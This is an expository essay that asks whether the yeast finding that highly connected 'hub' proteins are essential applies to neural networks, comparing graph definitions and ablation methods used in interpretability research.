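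A neural network would meet the conditions of He and Zhang's model if a small share of its connections were each indispensable, those connections were spread evenly among its units, and units differed in how many connections they had. In a standard transformer layer, every neuron takes its input from the same number of coordinates, so the number of connections doesn't make any neuron more likely than another to have an indispensable one. But the model would be easier to test in a neural network than in yeast, because an experimenter can set a single connection to zero and leave the two units it joins otherwise intact.

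### Belonging to a large essential complex

Proteins that share partners often belong to the same complex, which may explain why they tend to be alike in whether they are essential. If the cell needs a complex that fails when any one part is missing, then every part is essential. The parts are probably all nonessential if the cell can live without the complex.

In *A high-accuracy consensus map of yeast protein complexes*, Hart, Lee and Marcotte (2007) combined three large affinity-purification surveys and sorted 1,689 proteins into 390 complexes. Complexes in which more than 70% or fewer than 10% of the proteins were essential were more common than they would be if essential proteins were distributed at random, and those in between were rarer. All eight proteins in the exocyst, which helps deliver material to the cell's surface, were essential. The 64 complexes above 70% accounted for 32%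 of all essential genes in yeast.

This pattern explains why hubs are essential more often only if large complexes are essential more often than small ones, and *A complex based reconstruction of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae interactome* (2009) found that essential complexes tend to be large. A hypothetical cell might have one essential complex of 10 proteins and five nonessential complexes of two. On a map that links all the members of a complex, each essential protein would have nine partners and each nonessential protein would have one. Degree would predict essentiality perfectly, although no protein holds the network together and no single link is special.

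Zotenko and colleagues looked for such groups in their six maps, including groups larger than a single complex. They took a list of 192 biological processes, such as copying DNA, and searched the proteins involved in each process for a small core that all interact with one another. They then added any protein with enough links to the core, and repeated this step as the group grew. They set the required number of links separately for each map, so that about a quarter of its proteins ended up in one of these groups, or modules. They labelled a module essential if it contained significantly more essential proteins than a random selection of proteins from all the modules would.

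Hubs here are roughly the top 20% of proteins by degree. Between 76% and 85% of the hubs inside essential modules were essential, compared with 13% to 35% of the other hubs, which is close to the average for all proteins in the maps.

But this comparison is partly circular. The researchers chose the essential modules because they contained many essential proteins, so hubs inside them were bound to be essential more often than hubs outside. To measure this effect, they moved the "essential" labels to random proteins with the same distribution of degrees as the real essential ones and reran the whole procedure, 100,000 times for each map. After each shuffle, hubs were still essential more often, but any further tendency of essential proteins to cluster together was gone.

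| Type of yeast map | Essential share of hubs inside essential modules: real (shuffled) | Essential share of other hubs: real (shuffled) |
|---|---|---|
| Database, filtered for reliability | 80% (67%) | 26% (43%) |
| Small experiments from the literature | 80% (69%) | 32% (48%) |
| Interactions reported at least twice | 83% (70%) | 35% (51%) |
| Affinity purification | 76% (62%) | 24% (40%) |
| Computer predictions | 77% (65%) | 18% (36%) |
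| Two-hybrid | 85% (66%) | 13% (25%) |

The shuffled maps had a large gap too. In the filtered database map, for example, the real gap was 54 percentage points and the shuffled gap was 24. Across the six maps, the selection method alone produced between 40% and 57% of the gap. The rest reflects real clustering. The clearest evidence of this clustering is that hubs outside essential modules were essential much less often in every real map than in the shuffled data.

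Modules within a single process also differed sharply, so working in an important process was not enough to make a protein essential. One example in the filtered database map was the copying of certain genes into RNA by the enzyme RNA polymerase III. Every protein in the essential modules for this process was essential, and none in its other modules was.

The explanation also accounts for why the hub rule is stronger in affinity-purification maps than in two-hybrid maps. Affinity purification gives a protein a high degree simply for belonging to a large complex, and Wuchty and Uetz suggest that this causes the difference in both yeast and *E. coli*. If they are right, degree predicts essentiality largely because it roughly measures the size of a protein's complex.

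Song and Singh (2013), in *From Hub Proteins to Hub Modules*, tested this more directly by dividing each protein's links into internal ones, to proteins in the same narrowly defined biological process, and external ones, to proteins in different processes. In a map of 15,073 direct interactions, the rank correlation with essentiality was 0.25 for the number of internal links and zero for the number of external links. In two maps that included indirect interactions, the correlations were 0.35 for internal links and a little over 0.2 for external ones.

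Most of the advantage of internal links came from complexes. When Song and Singh removed the effect of complexes from their list of processes, internal links predicted essentiality no better than all links did. They also analyzed proteins in complexes separately, controlling for how many links each had within its complex. The correlation between total degree and essentiality then fell from 0.17 to −0.01 in the map of direct interactions. In the other two maps it fell from 0.32 to about 0.13, so complexes explained most, but not all, of the relationship in those maps.

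Research attention could bias this result, as it could the hub rule itself. Song and Singh repeated the work with two maps from large two-hybrid screens, leaving out experiments that had focused on a few chosen proteins. The number of internal links still correlated weakly with essentiality, while total degree showed no correlation in one of the maps. Using these maps removes much of the bias in the links, but the lists of processes and complexes still depend on what scientists have chosen to study.

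Some complexes contain both essential and nonessential proteins, and degree still matters inside them. Song and Singh examined 38 complexes that each had at least two essential and two nonessential proteins with internal links. In 29 of them, the essential proteins had more links within the complex, on average, than the nonessential ones. Song and Singh suggest that this is because the essential proteins help hold the complex together. If so, the connectivity explanation would still apply, but to the complex rather than the whole network.

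*All or nothing* suggests that a protein in a mostly essential complex may be nonessential because it has a backup within the complex, and that a protein in a mostly nonessential complex may be essential because it also belongs to another complex that the cell needs. But the evidence conflicts on whether proteins in several complexes are essential more often. In Song and Singh's list of complexes, 54% of these proteins were essential, compared with 38% of all proteins in complexes, while *Exploiting gene deletion fitness effects in yeast to understand the modular architecture* found no such difference.

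Research on fission yeast supports the view that losing one member of a complex has much the same effect as losing another. *Systematic analysis reveals the prevalence and principles of bypassable gene essentiality* examined 20 complexes with at least two essential genes that were candidates for rescue by another genetic change. All of these genes could be rescued in five complexes and none could in 11, while only four complexes were mixed.

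The complex explanation has the best support of the three, but it would apply to a neural network only under demanding conditions. The network would need groups of units that stop working when they lose a member. The most important groups would also have to be larger than the others, and the graph would have to link the members of each group. Groups of heads or neurons may not meet the first condition because their outputs add up, so a group could lose one member and still supply most of its usual total. If such groups exist, a unit's degree would be only an indirect sign that it belongs to one, and an auditor would do better to look for the groups themselves.

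## What would count as a hub in a neural network?

Biologists disagree about which yeast proteins are hubs, but they agree that an edge should represent a physical interaction between two proteins. Edges in a neural network have no such agreed meaning. A researcher can read every number inside a trained model and still has to decide which relationships between its units count as connections.

Researchers have built graphs from a network's wiring, the sizes of its weights, correlations between its units' activations (the units' values on each token), and estimates of how much one unit affects another. A unit can be a hub in one of these graphs and have an ordinary degree in another, so the hub rule would mean something different in each.

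### Counting the wires

The simplest graph has an edge wherever one unit feeds directly into another. In a standard transformer, this graph has no hubs. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a hidden state with 768 coordinates. Every neuron reads from and writes to all of them, so every neuron has the same degree, 1,536. The degrees are still equal if indirect links are counted, because the hidden state connects each neuron to every neuron in every other layer.

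Units can differ in degree if most of the possible connections are missing. In *Truly Sparse Neural Networks at Scale*, Curci, Mocanu and Pechenizkiyi (2021) trained networks that are simpler than transformers. These networks start with a random selection of connections and are rewired during training. One, which classified particle-physics data, had about 50,000 connections, compared with about two million in a fully connected version.

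OpenAI has done something similar with language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. A weight is the number by which a unit multiplies one of its inputs. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each nonzero weight is an edge. The nodes are neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the hidden state.

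In these models, some units have more connections than others. Gao and colleagues worked out how one model selects a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. The four main components have 41 edges in total, or about 10 each. In another model, six components that count nested brackets have 283 edges, or about 47 each.

However, closing the quotation uses only nine of the 41 edges. A unit's degree counts its connections for all behaviours, while an auditor usually wants to know about one. The same problem affects single connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can interpret many of the surviving weights individually, but notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

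According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so auditors will almost always examine dense models. The researchers have tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. This work is preliminary, and any hubs found this way would belong to the sparse model.

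### Adding up the weights

Weights in a dense network differ in size, so a researcher could define a unit's degree as the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Curci and colleagues did this with incoming weights and described the neurons with the highest sums as the network's main hubs. They removed neurons with low sums during training, which cut the physics network from about 50,000 connections to 10,000 with no loss of accuracy. This is weak evidence about hubs because the network kept training and could adapt to each removal.

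The deeper problem is that two networks can compute exactly the same thing with different weights. Take a neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, incoming weights w₁ and w₂, and one outgoing weight v. It uses ReLU, the function in the original transformer that turns negative sums into zero. The neuron therefore passes on

v × ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

Now multiply the incoming weights by a positive number c and divide the outgoing weight by c. Multiplying a number by c before applying ReLU has the same effect as multiplying by c afterwards, so

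(v/c) × ReLU(c·w₁x₁ + c·w₂x₂) = (v/c) × c × ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) = v × ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

The two factors cancel whatever the inputs are. If the neuron also adds a constant before applying ReLU, the constant has to be multiplied by c too. Here is an example with c = 10:

| | Original neuron | Rescaled neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 1 and 2 | 10 and 20 |
| Outgoing weight | 3 | 0.3 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 6 | 30.3 |
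| Activation when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 | 4 | 40 |
| Value passed on | 12 | 12 |

For this neuron the sum is 3c + 3/c, which can take any value from 6 upwards. A suitable choice of c could therefore make it the network's biggest hub without changing any output.

The trick is exact only for functions made of two straight lines that meet at zero, such as ReLU and the variant that Curci and colleagues designed. Many transformers use smooth curves, so the trick is not exact for their neurons. It is exact for attention heads, whatever function the neurons use. An experimenter can multiply a head's weights for extracting information from a token by 10 and divide its weights for writing that information elsewhere by 10.

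In practice, training produces one particular set of weights, and their sizes might still correlate with importance. Multiplying a neuron's incoming total by its outgoing total also partly solves the rescaling problem. In the example, the product is 9 both before rescaling (3 × 3) and after it (30 × 0.3).

### Rotating the hidden state

Rotating the axes of the hidden state also changes the weights that connect to it, without changing the input each neuron receives. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, x and y, and a neuron has a weight of 1 on x and 0 on y, so only x has an edge to it. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the model stores u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (y − x)/√2 instead. Since x = (u − v)/√2, the neuron receives the same number as before if its weights are about 0.71 on u and −0.71 on v, but both coordinates now have an edge to it.

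The same works with 768 coordinates. Let h be the hidden state, R a rotation, and Rᵀ the rotation that undoes it. We apply R to the output of every part that writes to the hidden state, so the model stores Rh instead of h. In every part that reads the hidden state, we replace the weights W with WRᵀ. Since WRᵀRh = Wh, each of these parts computes the same result from the hidden state as before.

This requires that nothing in the model treats coordinates individually. Transformers usually rescale the hidden state before each layer uses it. One common method, RMSNorm, divides it by a measure of its length, which a rotation doesn't change. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, but Gao and colleagues point out that these factors can be merged into the weights that follow. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. A rotation generally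 changes that average, so the subtraction has to be merged into other weights first.

The sparse models that Gao and colleagues built can't be rotated freely. At several points they keep only the largest quarter of the values and set the rest to zero, and a rotation would change which values they keep. It would also make most of the zero weights nonzero. Individual neurons can't be mixed like this in any model, because a function such as ReLU acts on each one separately.

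A hidden-state coordinate in an ordinary transformer may therefore be a hub only because of the choice of axes. Links between neurons are a safer basis for identifying hubs. A link's strength depends on how well the pattern one neuron writes matches the pattern another reads, and applying the same rotation to both patterns doesn't change the match.

But these links have a different fault, because they include connections that the model never uses. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, calculated them between learned features in an 18-layer model. Millions of features share one hidden state, so all of them are connected, including pairs that are never active together. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. The paper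 calls this interference. A feature could therefore have a high degree made up largely of unused connections.

### Correlating the activations

A correlation graph ignores the weights and records what the units do. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* builds one for each layer and each text. The units are hidden-state coordinates, which the study calls neurons. As the model reads a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, every coordinate produces a series of values, one per token. The edge between two coordinates is the Pearson correlation between their series. If the coordinates have values aₖ and bₖ at token k, and averages ā and b̄ over the text, then

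r = Σ (aₖ − ā)(bₖ − b̄) ÷ √[ Σ (aₖ − ā)² × Σ (bₖ − b̄)² ]

A negative correlation means that one series tends to fall as the other rises.

GPT-2's 768 coordinates form 294,528 pairs, and nearly every pair has some correlation. If each correlation counted as an edge, every coordinate would again have nearly the same degree, so a researcher must either add up each coordinate's correlations or discard the weak ones. Keeping the strongest 1% leaves about 2,945 edges, an average of about eight per coordinate.

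A coordinate's degree also depends on how the researcher treats negative correlations. Suppose a coordinate has a correlation of 0.8 with one other coordinate and −0.8 with another. Its degree is 0 if the researcher adds the numbers as they stand, 0.8 if they drop negative edges, and 1.6 if they ignore the signs. Ignoring the signs is easier to defend because, in a model that allows rotation, reversing the sign of a coordinate and of all the weights attached to it reverses the sign of all its correlations without changing the output.

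The graphs contain real information. A small network that used GPT-2's graph for each text could account for about 91% of the variation in perplexity between texts, compared with about 39% for a similar network that used activations. The hubs are also stable across texts. In two other models, nearly 40 of the 50 coordinates with the highest average degree were hubs in every text.

Even so, these hubs depend on the choice of axes. For any sample of text, the rotation used in principal component analysis makes all the correlations between coordinates zero. The rotated model would produce the same outputs, but its correlation graph over that sample would have no edges.

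Correlation also differs from binding. Proteins that bind to each other usually do different jobs, and the cell may need both, whereas highly correlated units carry similar signals, so one may be able to replace the other. A unit's high degree can therefore mean that other units duplicate its signal.

Suppose that units A, B and C are near-copies of one another, with a correlation of 0.95 between each pair, while unit D carries a signal of its own and has a correlation of 0.05 with each of them. All four vary by the same amount, with a variance of 1. The next layer needs the average of the three copies plus D:

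output = (A + B + C)/3 + D

Adding up each unit's correlations with the other three gives A, B and C a degree of 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.95 each, and D a degree of 0.15. We then replace one unit at a time with its average value and measure the mean squared error in the output.

| Unit or units removed | Degree | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.95 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| A, B and C together | 1.95 each | 0.97 |

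Removing A changes the output by a third of A's signal, and squaring one-third gives 0.11. D has by far the lowest degree, but removing it does nine times as much damage as removing A.

The last row shows how a correlation graph could still be useful. If a network keeps several copies of its most important signals, removing many hubs at once could do great damage even though removing any one does little. Testing this requires removing units in different combinations, because the graph doesn't record how later layers use the signals. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests every subset of small groups of neurons in this way, including a group of nine involved in adding the plural "-s".

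### Estimating effects on a given input

In an attribution graph, an edge estimates how much one unit contributes to another on particular inputs. The graph is therefore directed, and it leaves out connections that the model isn't using on those inputs.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues built graphs of this kind for a small language model, Pythia-70M. They first trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a sum of a few features from a large collection, plus an error term for whatever the features miss. Then they measured how much each feature affected the model's choice between words such as "is" and "are".

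For example, they could run the model on "The teacher" and then replace one feature's activation with the value it takes on "The teachers". The indirect effect of the feature is the resulting change in the model's preference for "are" over "is". Repeating this for every feature would be slow, so the researchers estimated it:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the preference changes as the activation changes. If an activation goes from 2 to 0 and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is −2 × 0.3 = −0.6. The simplest version of this method estimates the effect of every feature using two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which calculates all the gradients together. Marks and colleagues mostly used a slower version that takes gradients at 10 points between the old and new values. They scored edges similarly,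 by estimating how much one feature affects the preference through another, and kept only the nodes and edges whose scores passed a threshold.

The number of units needed depended heavily on the choice of unit. Fewer than 100 features and error terms could account for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 individual coordinates were needed to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because an error term can contain a lot of information.

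At Anthropic, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the model's neurons with learned features trained to reproduce their combined output. Attention patterns, meaning the weights that decide which tokens each head draws on, stay fixed at the values they had on the prompt. The edge from one feature to another is then

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

If a source has an activation of 2 on a prompt and a weight of 0.5, its edge on that prompt is 1. It has no edge on a prompt where it is inactive. This definition solves part of the rescaling problem. In the earlier example, the neuron's activation rose from 4 to 40 while its outgoing weight fell from 3 to 0.3, so their product stayed at 12.

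A correlation graph would tend to link near-copies of a feature to one another, whereas an attribution graph divides their combined effect among them, so each looks less important than the group. For example, when the model completed an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in slightly different contexts, and all three had positive edges to the same later features. The researchers merged the three by hand into one node, which changes the degree of every node connected to them.

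Degree also depends on how much of the graph a researcher keeps. With different cutoffs, the graph for another acronym had 236, 137, 55 or 27 nodes, so a node in the smallest graph can have at most 26 neighbours. Among later studies, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features, partly to save memory, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops every edge below a chosen strength.

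*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) shows how much the procedure can affect edge counts. The study examined a model trained on biological data from individual cells. An earlier analysis of 30 selected features found an average of 1,737 edges per feature, but tracing all 4,065 features in a layer gave an average of 343. Much of the drop probably comes from the newer analysis following effects through three later layers instead of 12. Per later layer, the averages are about 145 edges in the earlier analysis and 114 in the newer one.

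In the full graph, 72 features had more than 1,000 edges each. The study cites the yeast work of Jeong and colleagues and suggests that such hubs are bottlenecks through which information must flow. A high edge count can't establish that a feature is a bottleneck, since information may have many routes around it. In yeast, the hubs' role in holding the network together turned out to be a poor explanation of why they are essential.

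Attribution graphs also leave out part of a model's computation. Because Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed, their graphs don't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. When Anthropic's model answered a multiple-choice question, the graph showed it copying the letter of the right option but not how it had picked that option. In another test, the model refused a scrambled-text request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had caused the refusal.

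### Does degree predict damage or restate it?

A finding that the hubs in an attribution graph are critical could be partly circular, although this graph might seem the most likely of the four to have critical hubs. When Marks and colleagues have a single input with no contrasting one, they estimate the effect of ablating each feature by setting it to zero. They include a feature in the graph only if its estimated effect is large, and they keep only edges that also have large effects. Removing a feature with many edges is then likely to do damage, because the researchers selected that feature for its large estimated effect when ablated.

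Ameisen and colleagues compared their graphs with real ablations. They calculated each feature's influence on the output, including indirect routes through other features. If feature A supplies 50% of feature B's input and B supplies 40% of the output's input, the route through B has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A direct edge from A that supplies another 10% of the output's input brings A's influence to 0.3. On 20 prompts, influence was a better predictor of how much ablating a feature changed the model's output than the feature's direct edge to the output, and both were better predictors than the feature's activation. For effects of one feature on another, the rank correlation between influence and the measured change was 0.72.

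Part of this agreement follows from the method, because the researchers kept attention patterns fixed in the ablations too. They acknowledge that direct effects are then "nearly forced to be confirmed", so the real test is whether the graph correctly predicts later knock-on effects. The result supports influence, which is measured along whole routes through the graph, as a predictor of damage, but it doesn't show that a feature's degree predicts damage.

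The estimates can also be wrong. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares ways of using gradients to choose the nodes that matter for a task. On a benchmark of how well the chosen nodes preserve a model's performance, the simplest method averaged 0.15 and one that sampled gradients at 10 points averaged 0.47. Which nodes count as hubs in a model can therefore depend on the estimator.

Gao and colleagues avoided these estimates by searching for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task when every other node was held at its average value. Their search found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient scores did. But this method is even closer to restating ablation, because ablation decides which nodes belong to the circuit.

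A quick estimate of ablation damage is useful to an auditor even if it is circular as evidence for the hub rule. Testing the rule would require building the graph from one set of inputs and removing units while the network runs on another. Degree would also have to predict the damage better than each unit's own estimated effect does. Graphs based on wiring, weights or correlations avoid this circularity because they are built without using the effect of removing a unit.

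| Graph | What an edge means | How to compute degree | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | One unit feeds directly into another | Count the connections; all neurons tie in a dense transformer | The strength of each connection and whether the model uses it |
| Weights | One unit multiplies another's output by a nonzero number | Add up absolute weights; rescaling or rotation can change the total without changing the output | How active the units are, and whether they are ever active together |
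| Correlation | Two units' activations rise and fall together | Add up correlations, or count those above a threshold; depends on the treatment of signs and the choice of axes | Whether either unit affects the other or the output, and whether they are duplicates |
| Attribution | One unit has an estimated effect on another, or on the output through it, for given inputs | Add up or count the effects that pass a cutoff; depends on the inputs, the estimator and the cutoff | Inactive units, errors in the learned features and, in Anthropic's version, the causes of attention patterns |

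## What does an ablation measure?

Whichever graph a researcher uses to find hubs, testing the hub rule also requires a measure of the damage that removing a unit does. The usual one is the increase in the model's loss, a number that is higher when the output is worse:

ablation effect = average loss with the unit's output replaced − average loss of the intact model

For a language model, researchers usually average the loss over tokens, which gives the logarithm of the perplexity. If removing a unit raises perplexity from 20 to 25, the effect is an increase in average loss of ln 25 − ln 20, or about 0.22.

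*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) instead measures how far the ablated model's predictions move from the intact model's. Any change then counts as damage, even one that makes the model more accurate.

The effect also depends on what replaces the unit's output, which inputs the average covers, and whether the experimenter removes the output or only weakens it. With different choices, the same unit can look critical or irrelevant.

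### Choosing a replacement value

A biologist who deletes a gene leaves the cell with none of its protein. A unit can't be absent in the same way, because later layers still need a number as input. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so an experimenter has to put something in its place. There are four common choices:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero on every input.
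- Mean ablation uses the unit's average output over a sample of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the unit's output on a different input, chosen at random.
- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed, uses whichever constant gives the lowest average loss. They find it by starting from the mean and adjusting it in small steps.

Suppose a unit always outputs 5. It carries no information about the input, but the network learned its later weights with that 5 present. Replacing the 5 with zero shifts every later sum that includes it, so the unit may appear critical. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which is also 5, so nothing changes.

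The table compares this unit with two others. Each effect is the average squared change, assuming that the model passes on the unit's output unchanged.

| Unit's output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 or 6, equally often | 26 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 or 1, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In this simple case, the effect of mean ablation equals the variance of the unit's output. The effect of zero ablation is that variance plus the square of the average output, and the effect of resampling is twice the variance. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) similarly notes that zero ablation removes both an attention head's average output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

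Zero is sometimes a better replacement value than the mean. Suppose a unit outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, and a later neuron switches on when the unit's output is above 0.5. Mean ablation sets the output to 1, a value the unit never produces, and so keeps the neuron on for every input. This is wrong for 90% of inputs, compared with 10% for zero ablation, which keeps the neuron off.

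Mean ablation can also miss an important unit if the sample is too narrow. For example, a unit might output 5 on every dangerous request and 0 on everything else. If an experimenter averages its output over dangerous requests alone, the mean is 5, so replacing the output with the mean changes nothing on those requests. A sample that also included other requests would give a lower mean and could reveal the unit's role. Optimal ablation has the same problem if the experimenter chooses the constant using only dangerous requests.

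### Damage from unnatural values

Li and Janson separate two kinds of harm from ablation. Deletion is the loss of whatever the unit's output conveyed about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the value that replaces that output, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one or conflict with information from other units.

All four methods choose the replacement without regard to the current input, so they all delete everything the unit conveyed about that input. If zero ablation does more damage than optimal ablation, the extra damage must come from spoofing. Random replacements can't do better on average than the best constant, because their average loss is an average of the losses from fixed values.

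Li and Janson measured the difference in GPT-2, using sentences such as "After Ann and Bob arrived, Ann handed the keys to", where the model should answer "Bob". They ablated one attention head or one block (all the neurons in a layer) at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11% as much effect as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. So about 89% of the damage from zeroing that component came from the zero value itself rather than from lost information.

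They also compared each method with a more careful swap, which replaces the component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was closest to the swap's, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation. The swap needs matched pairs of sentences, which are hard to construct for many behaviours.

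Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how an unnatural value can mislead. In one of their examples, a small network sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its neurons computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

and outputs 0 on every natural input. The experimenter takes a class B input, (0, 0, 1, 0), and adds the difference between the average A input and the average B input. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the neuron now outputs 0.5. This alone changes the network's answer to A. The experiment appears to have found how the network recognises class A, but it has activated a neuron that plays no part in the network's normal behaviour.

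Resampling can also create unnatural inputs, even though each value it uses is natural. Suppose the values of two units always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible, but taking one value from each can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that mixing coordinates this way can produce unnatural combinations for almost any shape that the natural values form. These combinations are sometimes harmless, because later layers may ignore the difference.

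Spoofing can be severe in practice. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) examines registers, which are extra tokens that an image model processes alongside the pieces of the image. Zeroing the registers in one model, DINOv3, lowered its classification accuracy by 36.6 percentage points. But zeros are far from the registers' usual values. By one measure of the difference between distributions, zeroing the registers disturbed the model tens to hundreds of times more than replacing them with plausible values did. The study concludes that zeroing exaggerated how much the model depends on the registers' contents.

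### When do the methods agree?

Zero and mean ablation should give similar results when a unit's average output is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested this on the 1% of units most involved in various kinds of grammatical judgment. In five language models whose average activations were nearly zero, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

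*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared the two methods on six tasks in five models. The study removed circuits, the sets of parts that seem to matter most for a task. The correlation was 0.97 for circuits of heads and blocks, and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of single neurons.

In some cases the choice of replacement value hardly matters. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that had seen examples of addition in which every answer was one too high. Ablating one group of heads made the models return to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value chosen for each input.

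The choice of replacement matters much more when an experimenter replaces all but a few components to test whether those few are enough. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the model's original prediction survived this test in 33% of cases with zeros but only 3% with resampling. Zeros inflated the result because they also removed components that suppressed the prediction. When the researchers removed only the components they had identified, the results differed by seven points between methods. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) had already reported that circuits score lower on this kind of test with resampling than with mean ablation.

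The replacement value can also change which method of finding important units looks best. In *Matryoshka attribution*, some gradient-based methods performed well when researchers swapped in values from another input but much worse under zero ablation.

### Choosing what counts as damage

An average over many tasks can hide a large loss on one. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, review studies that tested whether neurons responding mainly to one class of image are especially important in image classifiers. These neurons were not especially important to overall accuracy. But when researchers looked at the class that suffered most from each ablation, they found a weak correlation between a neuron's selectivity and its importance, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some of the selective neurons were critical for a single class, but many were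 unimportant.

Testing only one task can mislead in the opposite way. If removing a unit ruins performance on that task, the unit might do something specific to the task or something that almost every task needs.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated the problem on a machine that people fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an Atari games console, with all 3,510 transistors that act as its switches. The simulated chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

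| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

A researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specific to a game. The results would probably not apply to other games either. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. Their choice of replacement may also have mattered, since forcing a transistor off could have broken different games.

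Two comparisons help to separate a specific role from general damage. One is to remove a random set of similar parts, since removing enough of any model will harm it. Li and Subramani divide the difference by the intact model's accuracy:

necessity = (accuracy after removing random parts − accuracy after removing the circuit) ÷ intact accuracy

If a model's accuracy is 90% when intact, 80% without the random parts and 30% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 30) ÷ 90, or about 0.56.

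The other comparison is to remove a circuit that belongs to a different task. Using their main selection method, Li and Subramani found that circuits made of heads and blocks failed this test. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. The circuits had high necessity but were not specific, largely because they shared many of the same blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points.

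Some small groups of heads pass both tests. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five heads in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a set of mathematics word problems by about 41% and its score on general abilities by about 1%. Removing five random heads lowered the mathematics score by about 6%. Mean ablation gave similar results. This is good evidence that the five heads matter more for mathematics than for the general abilities tested, though it doesn't show what they compute.

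### Choosing the inputs

Most yeast genes appear dispensable in rich medium, but that is only one environment. *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* (2008) reports 1,144 growth experiments on deletion strains exposed to various chemicals and other stresses. 97% of the gene deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition.

The study counted 97% of yeast genes as needed for optimal growth, not as essential for life, so a gene could qualify if the strain lacking it merely grew more slowly. Running many experiments also increases the risk of false alarms. If a gene has no real effect and each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly showing one, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 tests is about 63%. The 97% figure therefore depends on how strict the threshold for counting an effect was.

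Biologists can run so many tests because the strains are permanent. According to *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, researchers have used the collection to study nearly every aspect of yeast biology that they can measure on a large scale.

For a neural network, the test inputs correspond to the growth medium. Suppose a unit affects only one token in 1,000, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 2. The average loss then rises by 0.002, which would increase a perplexity of 20 to only 20.04. A test on ordinary text would probably miss the unit, but its effect would be large on inputs with many such tokens.

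The important units can vary even within a single task. Li and Subramani identified the most important parts of each model for 1,000 examples of each task. For a typical model and task, about 89% of the heads and blocks important for a given example were also important for at least half of the other examples. For single neurons, the figure was about 4%. A neuron's average effect on a task may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect on a particular input.

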